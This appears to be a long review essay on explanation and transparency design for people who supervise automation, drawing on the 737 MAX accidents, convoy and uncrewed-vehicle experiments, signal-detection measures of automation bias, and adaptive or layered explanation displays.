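The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents seem to be the extreme case. According to *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020), the first aircraft crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The second crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that Boeing had left out of the flight manual.

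In *Analyses of the Boeing 737-MAX Accidents*, Barshi explains that MCAS was meant to make the new model handle like the previous one, which had been the basis for its certification. When MCAS worked as intended, pilots would notice nothing unusual. In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe call the accidents a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency". They draw lessons from them for nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, because transparency researchers had given little attention to what happens to real crews.

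But the accidents only partly fit the objection, because the crews knew that something was wrong. They faced several alarms at once, and their confusion began before MCAS first acted. They had good reason to ask for an explanation but did not know what to ask about. The large wheels beside them turned as MCAS moved the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, but other automatic functions on a 737 turn the same wheels. The crews could not tell from the movement that a system they had never heard of was acting.

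An on-demand menu listing each automatic system by name would not have helped these pilots much. A button that answered "Why is the trim moving?" might have, since they could have pressed it without knowing that MCAS existed. They would still have needed time to press it and read the answer while struggling to control the aircraft.

An always-on display might have done better. One line showing that MCAS was pushing the nose down, and which sensor it was using, would have revealed the system the first time it acted. But that line would have competed with the other alarms. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how multiple alerts affected the crews. The NTSB found that Boeing had never evaluated how the combined alerts would affect pilots' ability to recognise which procedure to follow first, the radio station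 KALW (2019) reported. The crews did not react as Boeing and federal officials had expected.

The accidents are therefore strong evidence that operators need to know what automation they have, but weaker evidence about how to deliver explanations. Pilots who had learned about MCAS in training could at least have suspected it. We also can't infer from the accidents how often on-demand explanations fail, since people study them because they ended in disaster.

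### Can an alert prompt the question?

Supporters of on-demand designs can reply that brief alerts can direct operators to explanations worth opening, so operators don't have to notice every problem unaided. Operators can still decide whether and when to read an explanation, whereas in a system-triggered design the full explanation appears automatically.

In a paper in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues describe such an arrangement. They built explanations into a command system that lets one person supervise more than a dozen uncrewed vehicles. If an updated intelligence report means an aircraft's task needs another look, the operator gets a notification that an explanation is available. The explanation is a narrated presentation by a virtual human, with a map and a timeline, which would be very intrusive if it started unprompted. The paper does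 not test whether the notifications lead to better decisions.

The 737 MAX's "AOA Disagree" alert might have prompted crews to ask what the automation was relying on. It was supposed to appear when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, and MCAS could go wrong if just one of these sensors failed. But in its final report on the aircraft, the US House Transportation Committee describes how the alert came to be non-functioning on the MAX and how several chances to deal with the problem passed. Even a working alert would have been one more message among many, and a crew that had never heard of MCAS might not have realized that the disagreement could affect the automation.

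An alert also requires a sign of trouble that the system can detect. Software can easily compare two sensors, but when the Recommender misses a rain symbol, nothing in its calculation suggests that rain has been left out, so no alert appears. Operators who have learned to expect an alert when something is wrong might then be even less likely to open the explanation.

People may not make good use of a warning even when they get one. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, a note gave the AI's confidence in its suggestion whenever that confidence was low. People who saw these notes did not do significantly better than people who saw the same suggestions and explanations without them.

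The NASA pilots had more success with a simpler cue, the chance of a safe landing, which the planner showed with each recommendation. They did not have to wait for an alert or decide whether to ask for the number. But nobody knows what they would have done if the number had been falsely reassuring.

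## Do explanations help operators catch the automation's errors?

Explanations can help operators catch errors, but they help operators accept good advice more consistently than they help them reject bad advice. In one Army experiment, people who saw a short reason for each recommendation accepted about a third as much wrong advice as people who saw none. But in the vehicle task, a much richer display has not clearly helped operators catch errors. The difference seems to depend on whether the explanation points to something the operator can check against other evidence, and whether the operator still checks it.

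### Why one accuracy score is not enough

An operator can reject good advice, which researchers call disuse, or accept bad advice, which they call misuse. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors, and because most advice is right, the figure mainly reflects how often the operator accepts good advice.

Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, and a new display raises the hit rate from 87 to 91 per cent but lowers the correct rejection rate from 74 to 64 per cent. The 4-point rise applies to 80 per cent of decisions and adds 3.2 points to overall accuracy, while the 10-point fall applies to the other 20 per cent and subtracts 2.0 points. Overall accuracy rises from 84.4 to 85.6 per cent, although operators now miss 36 per cent of the aid's errors instead of 26 per cent.

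Whether the display helps overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Over 100 decisions, it prevents 3.2 wrongful rejections and causes 2 wrongful acceptances, so it does more harm than good if accepting bad advice is over 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. With an aid that is right 99 per cent of the time, the same changes in acceptance rates would prevent 3.96 wrongful rejections and cause 0.1 wrongful acceptances, raising the break-even ratio to about 40. In safety-critical work the actual ratio could be even higher, because rejecting a good route may waste some fuel, while accepting a bad one may destroy an aircraft.

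Sensitivity and response bias show what has changed in the operator's judgement. With the old display, the operator had a hit rate of 0.87 and accepted 26% of the wrong advice. The z values of these two rates are 1.126 and −0.643. Using the formulas given earlier, sensitivity is the first z value minus the second, or 1.77, and bias is minus half their sum, or −0.24. The figures for the new display are calculated the same way.

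| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Overall accuracy | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.77 | 1.70 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.24 | −0.49 |

Sensitivity (d′) hardly changes, but the bias towards agreeing doubles. Operators tell good advice from bad about as well as before, but they agree with it more often. An earlier example showed that d′ can also rise without operators catching more errors, so a designer needs to see both rates as well as the sensitivity and bias calculated from them.

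### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring automation too little because it seems to be working, usually when other tasks also need attention. Automation bias is complacency in decision-making. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, measured it by counting how often people accepted wrong advice.

Accepting wrong advice doesn't prove that someone was complacent, because people can check carefully and still misjudge. So Wright and colleagues also timed the decisions, reasoning that a quick wrong answer suggests little thought. The two measures gave conflicting results in their first experiment. The group that accepted wrong advice least often was also the quickest when it did accept it, taking about 6 seconds compared with 8 in the other groups.

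Checking less can also be sensible. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites theorists who argue that verifying a historically reliable system less often is a good adaptation. An operator who examines every recommendation from an excellent aid has less time for other tasks. An explanation could help by making each check quick enough to be worth doing, but only if operators use it to check.

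### Two experiments with a convoy

In each of Wright and colleagues' experiments, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles crossing a simulated city. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended leaving the planned route at 18 points, and six of those recommendations were wrong. Participants could spot the wrong ones by using a commander's messages about whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation.

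One group of 20 got only the recommendation. A second group also got the reason for it, such as dense fog on the route. A third group got the recommendation, the reason, and the age in hours of the report behind the reason.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: correct advice rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
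| Second experiment: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: correct advice rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, people without reasons accepted 54 per cent of the wrong advice, while those with reasons accepted 19 per cent and still accepted nearly as much good advice. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a sensitivity of about 1.4 without reasons and 2.2 with them, and a bias of −0.79 and −0.23 respectively. The reasons helped people catch errors, and workload ratings did not rise significantly.

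The reason probably helped by showing people which message mattered. Someone who read that RoboLeader was trying to avoid fog could spot the mistake if they remembered the commander reporting that the fog had lifted.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age made the advice ambiguous because nobody had told participants how to use it. They think participants who were unsure deferred to RoboLeader. The age was only a number of hours, so reading time was unlikely to be the problem.

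The second experiment used new participants and a map that now showed hazards on the alternative route as well as the planned one. RoboLeader's explanations were also more detailed, listing each hazard and its weight (high, medium or low). This time, neither kind of explanation significantly changed how much wrong advice people accepted.

Participants who were given no reasons accepted 1.00 of the 6 wrong recommendations in this experiment, down from 3.25 in the first, but they also rejected 3.75 of the 12 correct ones, up from 0.85. By the same rough calculation, their sensitivity was almost the same in both experiments (about 1.4 in the first and 1.5 in this one), while their bias moved from −0.79 to +0.24. This experiment's fuller map may mainly have made people more willing to reject advice. The comparison is tentative because the two experiments had different participants and gave them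 different information.

The conditions also favored explanations. Once a participant acknowledged a recommendation, the simulation paused until they had decided, whereas a real convoy would have kept moving. Participants could therefore read a reason without missing anything on the cameras.

### Higher stakes and less checking

People catch more errors when mistakes cost them more money. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect decision aid. They could check its advice with a calculator, but paid a small financial penalty to use it. The payment scheme also made some decisions riskier than others. On high-risk decisions, participants used the calculator more, rejected more wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

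The researchers also varied the aid's transparency between groups. People with the more transparent aid used the calculator less and, unlike the others, spent no more time on high-risk decisions than on low-risk ones. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was no different.

Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit. They are right if the display gave people the information they would otherwise have got from the calculator. But people would also check less if the display merely reassured them. The NASA pilots also checked less when the aid showed them more, opening fewer weather reports. These participants, unlike the pilots, sometimes received wrong advice, and the fuller display did not improve their decisions overall.

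### An aid that is usually right

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a version of the vehicle task with 193 participants. Some had a Recommender that was reliable on 65 per cent of 120 missions, and others had one reliable on 90 per cent. Each person saw the Recommender's final scores either alone (the "medium" display) or with the working behind them (the "high" display). A response counted as a hit only if the person accepted the right plan and also said correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

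With the medium display, people scored fewer hits when the Recommender was less reliable, but with the high display, reliability made no significant difference to the hit rate. Seeing the Recommender's working apparently let people recognise its good advice even when it had often been wrong.

Showing the aid's working did not give the same protection against trusting a good aid too much. With the high display, people rejected 76 per cent of wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65 per cent from the more reliable one. People using the more reliable Recommender with the medium display rejected 67 per cent, so the high display's extra detail did not help them catch its errors.

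The researchers suspect that people looked less closely at the graphs once the Recommender had proved reliable. Correct decisions were fastest when the Recommender was reliable and the display was detailed, which is consistent with this. But without eye tracking, the researchers could not tell whether people had ignored the graphs or misunderstood them. The evidence for the 11-point drop is also modest. It comes from a planned comparison, and the overall test did not show that reliability affected correct rejections differently on the two displays. Each person in the more reliable condition also had at most 12 wrong recommendations to reject.

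The automation's reliability differed between groups but stayed the same for each person. The experiment therefore can't show whether an explanation would help an operator notice when a reliable system gets worse, for instance after a software update or a change in the weather.

### Does it help if the automation admits doubt?

An aid could also show operators when to be careful. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 100 vehicle missions with the sparse screen and 100 with the detailed one. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and the labels were accurate.

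The detailed screen had the same effect as in the group's other experiments. Among students who saw no confidence labels, it raised the hit rate from 85 to 91 per cent but barely changed the correct rejection rate, which was 72 per cent with one screen and 73 per cent with the other.

The confidence labels made no difference to average performance, but they did affect students' decisions. When the label changed from "somewhat" to "highly" confident, the hit rate rose from 87 to 91 per cent and the correct rejection rate fell from 74 to 64 per cent (the rates used in the worked example above). Students became more likely to agree with the advice, but not significantly better at telling whether it was correct.

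The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to check the graphs when the graphs were most useful. The detailed screen should then have helped more when labels were present, but it did not. Students were especially likely to accept wrong recommendations labeled "highly confident". In each block of 100 missions, five of the 25 wrong recommendations carried that label, and students accepted more than a third of these.

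Confidence information worked better in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter that the paper cites. Pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias when deciding how to deal with ice on the aircraft. But when that aid's confidence was low, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by always disagreeing with it then, and some did. A label that means the advice is right 60 per cent of the time is harder to use, because the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong and the operator has to find a specific reason to reject it.

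### More trust is not better trust

An operator's trust does not become better calibrated if it rises by the same amount for good and bad recommendations.

In the experiment with confidence labels, average trust on a 1-to-5 scale rose from 2.41 with the sparse screen to 2.60 with the detailed one. The Recommender was right equally often with both. Participants may have trusted it too little with the sparse screen or too much with the detailed one, and a single rating at the end of each block can't show which. The Army aviators' trust results don't settle this question either.

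The students' behaviour is more informative. Without confidence labels, they accepted 85 per cent of right advice and 28 per cent of wrong advice with the sparse screen, compared with 91 per cent of right advice and 27 per cent of wrong advice with the detailed screen. The gap between the two rates grew from 57 to 64 points, so their reliance matched the quality of the advice somewhat better with the detailed screen, but nearly all the improvement came from accepting more of the right advice.

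There are at least two ways an explanation could raise trust without calibrating it. First, people may take the explanation as a sign of competence. A system that produces three neat graphs can look competent even to someone who hasn't read them. If so, graphs with no useful content should also raise trust.

Careful readers face a different risk, because following the reasons for a conclusion requires them to briefly imagine that it is true, which can make it seem more likely. An operator who works through the case for Plan A but not the case for Plan B may end up more convinced by Plan A. Researchers could test this by asking some operators to explain why Plan B might be better. The vehicle experiments do not separate these two effects from each other, or from a justified rise in trust in an aid that makes the work easier.

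Wright and colleagues' first experiment shows that trust ratings can be misleading. On a scale from 12 to 84, trust averaged 58.6 without reasons, 54.4 with reasons, and 61.6 with reasons and report ages. The group given reasons alone caught the most errors but trusted RoboLeader least, although its ratings were significantly lower only than those of the group also given report ages. A designer choosing between the two explanations by trust ratings would have picked reasons with report ages, even though people given that explanation accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as those given reasons alone.

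People may learn how far to trust a system mainly from experience. In the reliability experiment, average trust was 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable Recommender and 2.30 for the less reliable one, and the level of detail on the display made no significant difference. Many operators never get the feedback that participants had after each mission, because nobody can be certain what would have happened under the other plan.

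### Explanations that expose the mistake

Defenders of transparency can fairly argue that these results don't count against all explanations, because some let operators see the error itself. When the map shows a rain symbol that the graph lacks, the operator can find the mistake by comparing the two, without having to decide whether the Recommender seems trustworthy. An operator told only that "Plan A has the better fuel score" has nothing comparable to check.

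Wright and colleagues' first experiment supports this reply, and so does the review by van de Merwe and colleagues. In one experiment in the review, greater transparency improved both correct acceptances and correct rejections, and in a similar one, people gave more correct responses to proposed plans. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency lowered both the correct rejection rate and sensitivity.

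The bar graphs are designed to expose errors, but they have not clearly raised the correct rejection rate across the six vehicle experiments. One possible reason is that on some missions the operator has to notice that a symbol is missing, which is easy to overlook. On other missions the symbol is present but the number beside it is wrong, so the operator must compare it with the number on the map. RoboLeader's reason, by contrast, named the hazard, and a message from the commander contradicted it.

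An operator who finds an error must also decide whether it is serious enough to reject the plan. Some of the Recommender's mistakes were too small to matter, so students could spot one and still accept the plan, sometimes wrongly. Including harmless errors was reasonable because real systems make them too.

This kind of explanation also depends on the operator having independent evidence to check it against. If the map and the Recommender both use a weather report that omits the rain, the graph will match the map and both will be wrong. The explanation may then do harm, because an operator who carefully compares the two will be reassured. Showing where an input came from might help, provided the operator has another source to compare it with.

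### Why rare failures matter most

A broader version of the same trade-off appears across 18 experiments that compared more automation with less. More automation generally improved performance while it worked, but when it failed and people had to take over, those who had been using more of it generally did worse. The trade-off was stronger where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

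The Recommender and RoboLeader are both past that line, since each proposes what to do. An explanation gives back some of the information that the operator no longer has to work out, so it may help when the automation fails. But the operator still starts from the automation's recommendation. These experiments also measured how operators take over after an obvious breakdown, which is different from noticing one bad recommendation among many good ones. Researchers who studied licensed nuclear crews have questioned how well the trade-off applies to complex work.

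The comparison is still useful because it shows what results from routine decisions leave out. A display can make hundreds of ordinary decisions faster and easier but leave the operator less prepared for the one where the automation is wrong. An average over all those decisions would still favour the display.

Laboratory tasks probably make errors easier to catch than they would be at work. A student whose aid is wrong on a quarter of missions sees a bad recommendation every few minutes and is reminded to keep checking, while an operator whose system fails once in a thousand decisions may go weeks without seeing one. If the drop in correct rejections from 76 to 65 per cent as reliability rose from 65 to 90 per cent reflects a real loss of vigilance, people using a much more reliable system could miss considerably more errors. None of the four sets of experiments above tested an aid that was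 right more than about 90 per cent of the time.

### What this means for explanations on request

Almost all of this evidence comes from fixed displays. Wright and colleagues assigned each person one kind of explanation, and participants in the experiments on reliability and confidence also had no choice in what they saw. The direct evidence on whether a request button helps people detect errors comes from Tatasciore and colleagues, whose student participants did not reject significantly more wrong advice when they could choose whether to see an explanation.

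In the first of their two experiments, the average correct rejection rate was highest with the sparse screen, lower when students could choose to look at the graphs, and lowest when the graphs were always on. The differences were not significant (p = .09), so they may be due to chance. This order is what one would expect if the graphs encouraged agreement, and the results give no sign that choosing to look made students more critical.

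Loft and colleagues' calculator study is the closest thing to a second test, because people chose when to check. They checked more when the stakes were high, whereas Tatasciore and colleagues' students did not open the graphs significantly more often on high-risk missions. Perhaps when a mistake would be serious, people would rather do their own calculation than read more from a system they doubt. But the two tasks differed in other ways, and nobody has offered people both tools at once.

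An operator who never opens an on-demand explanation is in much the same position as the people in the convoy experiments who saw no reasons for the advice. In the first experiment, people who saw no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong advice. In the second, where the map already showed the hazards on both routes, such people accepted a sixth of it, and showing reasons made no significant difference. Leaving an explanation closed may therefore be most dangerous when the operator's main display lacks the evidence to question the advice.

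In a direct test, researchers would plant wrong recommendations on missions that look easy as well as on ones that look hard, and record every request for an explanation. They could then measure how often people open the explanation when the advice is wrong, and how often they reject the advice after seeing the explanation. If people rarely opened it, that would mean they don't know when to ask, and a more visible button might help. If they opened it but rarely rejected the advice, that would mean the explanation doesn't reveal the error, and a different explanation would be needed.

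## Can timing, triggers or layering do better than either extreme?

Other designs may do better than either extreme, but the evidence is thin. Instead of showing explanations all the time or only at the press of a button, designers could move them to quieter periods, keep a short cue on the screen with the detail behind it, let the system adjust the detail, or fit the explanation to the person. The short cue has the best evidence from professionals, because the hurried NASA pilots seem to have used the chance of a safe landing to decide when to look further. The main experiments on the other designs used people recruited at universities or online, not trained operators under time pressure.

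### Explaining before and after the mission

Operators are often busiest just when the automation has most to explain. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, argues that much of the explanation can come in a briefing beforehand or a debriefing afterward, so the operator needs less during the mission. The Army researchers' advice to explain in training and quiet periods is based on the same idea, as are replay tools for air traffic controllers.

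Suppose a navigator on shore studies an uncrewed ship's plan before it sails. The ship will follow the coast until 14:00 and then cross a shipping lane, slowing down if another vessel comes within two miles. At 13:30 the navigator knows what the ship is doing, why, and what comes next, without reading a display. If the ship slows at 14:20, the navigator can infer that another vessel is probably nearby, so the software only has to report departures from the plan.

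But if the ship slows because an engine is failing, a well-briefed navigator may wrongly assume that another vessel is close and not check for other causes. A briefing covers only what the planners foresaw, and although a debriefing can deal with surprises, it can only improve later decisions.

*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) applies Miller's argument to people who defend against small drones. The Air Force software these operators use ranks possible responses by factors such as threat level and time. It doesn't explain why a response is unavailable. Under some conditions it can also act on its own, which confuses operators who don't know those conditions. Barber and colleagues propose teaching the system's purpose in training, covering its methods in the briefing before each mission, and reviewing its behaviour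 afterwards. During the mission, the operator might then need only an occasional clarification.

The paper's example suggests dividing the content between a briefing and the screen. The rules that let the software act by itself could go in the briefing if they stay the same throughout a mission. A drone's predicted position has to be on the screen because it changes every second. The paper offers guidelines and a planned experiment, so it is not yet evidence that the approach works.

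*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations given after a mission. Sixty-six people supervised two self-driving ground vehicles, took over when one stopped for a hazard, and corrected the vehicles when they flagged the wrong objects. They also counted objects in a series of pictures, which kept them busy. After the first mission, an experimenter went over four moments from it with each person, who then did a second mission on a new map.

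Some people watched a replay with coloured overlays that showed the hazards, the vehicle's level of automation, and their own control inputs. Others watched a plain screen recording, and the rest only listened to the experimenter.

| Format of the review | Gain in task performance | Gain in situation awareness | Gain in awareness among those who started below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with overlays | 24% | 19% | 72% |
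| Screen recording | 16% | 10% | 22% |
| Talk only | 20% | 20% | 42% |

Performance improved clearly after the review, and situation awareness rose from 22 to 24 points out of 30 (p = .05). But every group had a review, so the improvement could be due to practice alone, as Dallas and colleagues acknowledge.

In the main analysis, the formats did not differ significantly in how much they improved situation awareness (p = .64), and people who only listened gained as much on average as those who saw the replay. The abstract's claim that the replay improved awareness more than the other formats is based on the 28 people who started with below-average awareness, and even among them the difference was not significant (p = .10). The extra transparency in the replay may help people who have lost track of what the vehicles are doing, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

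Giving drivers information in advance seems to affect how they react to failures. In *The More You Know* (2019), a study of highly automated driving, people trusted the car less for a while after it malfunctioned or asked them to take over, and their trust recovered as they drove on without errors. Explaining the system openly before the first drive prevented this drop.

Drivers' trust should stay steady after some failures and fall after others. A driver who knows that the car can't follow faded lane markings learns nothing new when it fails on them, so has no reason to trust it less. But if the car fails in a way that nobody mentioned, the driver should trust it less, and a briefing that prevented this would be harmful.

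The drivers in that study got their information before the drive began, so the result doesn't show whether a car should explain each manoeuvre before or after making it. An explanation beforehand gives the driver a chance to object, for example to a lane change. When the car brakes for a pedestrian, there is no time to explain first, and an explanation afterwards can only help the driver know what to expect next time.

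### A short cue with the detail behind it

In a layered design, one number, line or symbol stays on the screen, and the operator opens the rest of the explanation when it seems worthwhile. The cue has to be quick to read and show when the detail matters, as the NASA planner's landing probability did.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) hints at what the cue should contain. Participants shared control of a robot that had to infer their goals. Showing them everything the robot believed about their possible goals did not consistently improve coordination or trust. The paper recommends making the robot's inferred goal easy to read and matching any further detail to the task. The study did not test a display that changes with the situation.

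*Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) compared brief explanations that were always visible with ones that appeared only some of the time. Forty-four people watched 30-second first-person videos of everyday activities and imagined doing the activities themselves. A simulated smartwatch beside the video then recommended an action on a digital device, such as searching for a cooking video, and they accepted or dismissed it.

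Each person made ten decisions in each of four conditions. One had no explanation, and another had a scrollable paragraph of text. The third always showed four labelled icons for the person's goal, activity, location and the object in use. The fourth, adaptive condition showed the same icons automatically when the system had low confidence in its recommendation, and hid them behind a button when its confidence was high, so it was partly system-triggered and partly on-demand.

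| Compared with no explanation | Always-on text | Always-on icons | Adaptive icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide (probably seconds) | +4.6 | +1.9 | +2.7 |
| Recommendations accepted (percentage points) | −0.4 | +6.8 | +0.9 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (7-point scale) | +0.48 | +0.70 | +0.27 |
| Understanding of the AI (7-point scale) | +1.11 | +1.03 | +0.83 |

*Some figures are calculated from other comparisons in the paper.*

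Every kind of explanation took time, but the icons took less than half as much as the text. People also found the icons easier to read but less satisfying as explanations, and 23 of the 44 said the icons or the connections between them were hard to understand.

Hiding the icons half the time did not make people faster than always showing them. With the adaptive version, they took slightly longer on average and were less satisfied with the recommendations. In interviews, 28 people said they wanted more control over how much explanation they saw, but 30 disliked the extra effort of using the adaptive version, so many evidently held both views.

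The higher acceptance rate with always-on icons may not be an improvement, because the system had low confidence in half of its recommendations and the study did not measure whether people accepted the right ones. In a control room, faster agreement with doubtful advice would be a failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that the icons gave people less time to overthink, and warn that the resulting trust may be superficial.

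The task was not safety-critical. A bad recommendation had no consequences, and participants had no second task. One participant said they would dismiss the explanation while driving instead of stopping to read it. The study therefore supports short explanations over long ones on a small screen, but it can't show whether an operator watching traffic would notice a warning in four icons.

A cue can also be too short. Gegoff and colleagues' medium display may have had this problem, because it gave people scores without the working they needed to check them. A reassuring cue that is wrong may do harm by discouraging the operator from opening the detail that would expose the mistake.

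Whether an adaptive cue appears at the right moment depends on how well the system can judge its own advice. Wang and colleagues had three people rate how likely 27 of the recommendations were to be correct. The language model's stated confidence barely correlated with their ratings (r = 0.17). The researchers raised the correlation to 0.56 by asking the model the same question several more times and lowering its confidence when the answers differed. The improved measure still accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings, so a system that used it would sometimes hide the explanation of a bad recommendation.

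### Letting the system adjust the detail

A system can estimate the operator's state of mind instead of its own reliability. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a controller that changes the level of detail according to a person's estimated trust and workload.

They used an online game in which a person searches 15 buildings, half of which contain gunmen. Searching in light armour takes 3 seconds, but meeting a gunman in it adds a 20-second penalty. Searching in heavy armour always takes 7 seconds and is safe. A robot inspects each building first and recommends which armour to wear, and it is right 70 per cent of the time.

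The robot's report has three levels of detail. The low level gives the robot's finding and recommendation, the medium level adds a bar showing how much danger its sensors detected, and the high level adds seven thermal images from inside the building, so the person can look for gunmen themselves.

The controller can't observe trust or workload, so it infers trust from whether the person follows the advice and workload from how long the person takes to respond. Akash and colleagues fitted this model to the choices of 196 people who had used all three levels. For each building, the controller goes through a loop:

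1. It starts with the probability that the person's trust is high and the probability that their workload is high. Before the first building, these are 87 and 69 per cent.
2. It takes account of which armour the robot is recommending and whether the robot's previous recommendation was right.
3. It calculates which level of detail should give the best results over this building and later ones, and displays that level.
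4. It records whether the person follows the advice and how quickly they respond.
5. It updates both probabilities and returns to step 2 for the next building.

The update in step 5 uses Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of each state of trust and workload. The sum over all the old states predicts the person's new state after a, which stands for the recommendation, the robot's last result and the level of detail. The term p(o | s′) then corrects the prediction using o, the person's actual response.

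A single response can greatly change the controller's estimate of trust. In the fitted model, people reject advice 2.1 per cent of the time when their trust is high and 99.7 per cent of the time when it is low. If the controller predicts an 80 per cent chance of high trust and the person then rejects the advice, that chance falls to 0.80 × 0.021 / (0.80 × 0.021 + 0.20 × 0.997), or about 8 per cent.

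The designer also has to decide what counts as a good result. The controller maximises

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

where R_T is a penalty for the seconds that the person's choice of armour is expected to cost, and R_W is a penalty for the seconds spent making the choice. A higher ζ puts more weight on correct decisions. With ζ at 0.50 the controller never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. At 0.91 and 0.95 it showed them when the person's trust was very probably high.

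A person about to accept the advice without checking has the most to gain from independent evidence, though a designer might expect doubters to need the most explanation. In the fitted model, the images were usually the level most likely to move someone from high trust to low.

The model also fits the idea that an explanation can save people work. When their workload was already high, it was less likely to stay high with the medium level than with the low one. Akash and colleagues think the sparsest report left people unsure what to do, so they spent more effort deciding.

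### How well the controller worked

Akash and colleagues tested three settings of the controller in two online studies, keeping data from 100 people in one and 97 in the other. Among the fixed displays, the high level, which always included the thermal images, led to the best decisions but slower responses. The controller's results fell between those of the fixed low and high levels on both measures, and a higher ζ moved them closer to the high level. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with the fixed medium level but took longer.

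The controller lets a designer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it did not beat the fixed displays on both. Where a wrong decision matters far more than a few seconds' delay, the results support leaving the images on.

It is also unclear whether estimating trust and workload helped. A display that showed each level just as often, but on buildings picked at random, might also have fallen between the extremes. Without that comparison, the benefit may have come from showing the images less often, regardless of the person's trust or workload.

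There seem to be no tests from 2025 or 2026 of this kind of controller with trained operators under time pressure, though one may exist. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes, but does not test, a similar arrangement for people who supervise autonomous ships remotely. The detail, timing and form of an explanation would depend on the operational risk and the operator's state. A designer who adopted it would need a rule for when these two criteria conflict, because a near collision calls for more explanation just as the operator has less capacity to read it.

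### When the estimate is wrong or the display changes

The armour game shows how easily such a controller could misread someone. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30 per cent chance of gunmen. Following that advice costs 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23, or 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour costs 7. Without other evidence, the best strategy is therefore to wear heavy armour every time and reject all the robot's recommendations of light armour. People who did this would be making good decisions, but the controller would treat each rejection as a sign that their trust had collapsed. (Participants didn't know how often the robot was wrong, so few are likely to have worked this out.)

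Response time is also ambiguous, because a person may be slow from having too much to do or from examining the images carefully. A controller that simplified the screen for slow responders could remove evidence that careful operators were using. The model also assumes that trust affects only whether people follow advice and that workload affects only how fast they respond, but an overloaded operator may accept advice to save time.

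If operators set the level of explanation themselves, the system doesn't have to infer what they are thinking, but Tatasciore and colleagues found that this made people no more accurate than a fixed setting. The system can also give explanations when certain events occur, such as a change of plan. This doesn't require inferring the operator's thoughts either, but the system can still miss errors that don't show up in its own data.

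Changing the display may cause problems even when the estimate is right. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to data from people who saw one level of detail throughout each mission, but the controller sometimes switched levels rapidly from one building to the next. They acknowledge that switching might affect trust and workload, an effect the model does not include.

The vehicle experiment that switched screens at random gives some reason for concern, since the students may never have settled into a routine for using the graphs. An operator who expects a graph in one corner may look there and find nothing. The empty space is also ambiguous, because the system might have removed the graph either because the advice was safe or because it estimated that the operator was too busy to read it. An operator who assumed the first reason when the second was true would be wrongly reassured during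 a busy period.

Designers could reduce this risk by keeping each item in a fixed place, changing the level only between decisions, and showing why it changed. These precautions are inferred from the problem and still need testing. Showing the reason for a change also gives operators more to read.

### Fitting the explanation to the person

Some people rarely open explanations that would help them. A designer could show explanations automatically to these people and let everyone else open them with a button. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tried automatic explanations in tutoring software that teaches an algorithm for solving puzzles with constraints. The software gives hints and can explain, over six pages, why it gave each one.

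Earlier research on the software had found that students who did not much enjoy demanding mental work paid less attention to the explanations, and that less conscientious students learned more when explanations were available, while more conscientious students learned less. Bahel and colleagues therefore recruited students who scored low on both traits in questionnaires. In one group, the first page of the explanation appeared with each hint, and students who tried to close it within 27 seconds saw a message asking them to reconsider. The other group had to press a button to see any explanation.

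| | Explanation opened automatically | Explanation on request |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 20 | 16 |
| Saw the first page | 20 | 7 |
| Went beyond the first page | 14 | 3 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Share of possible improvement achieved on the test | 70% | 20% |

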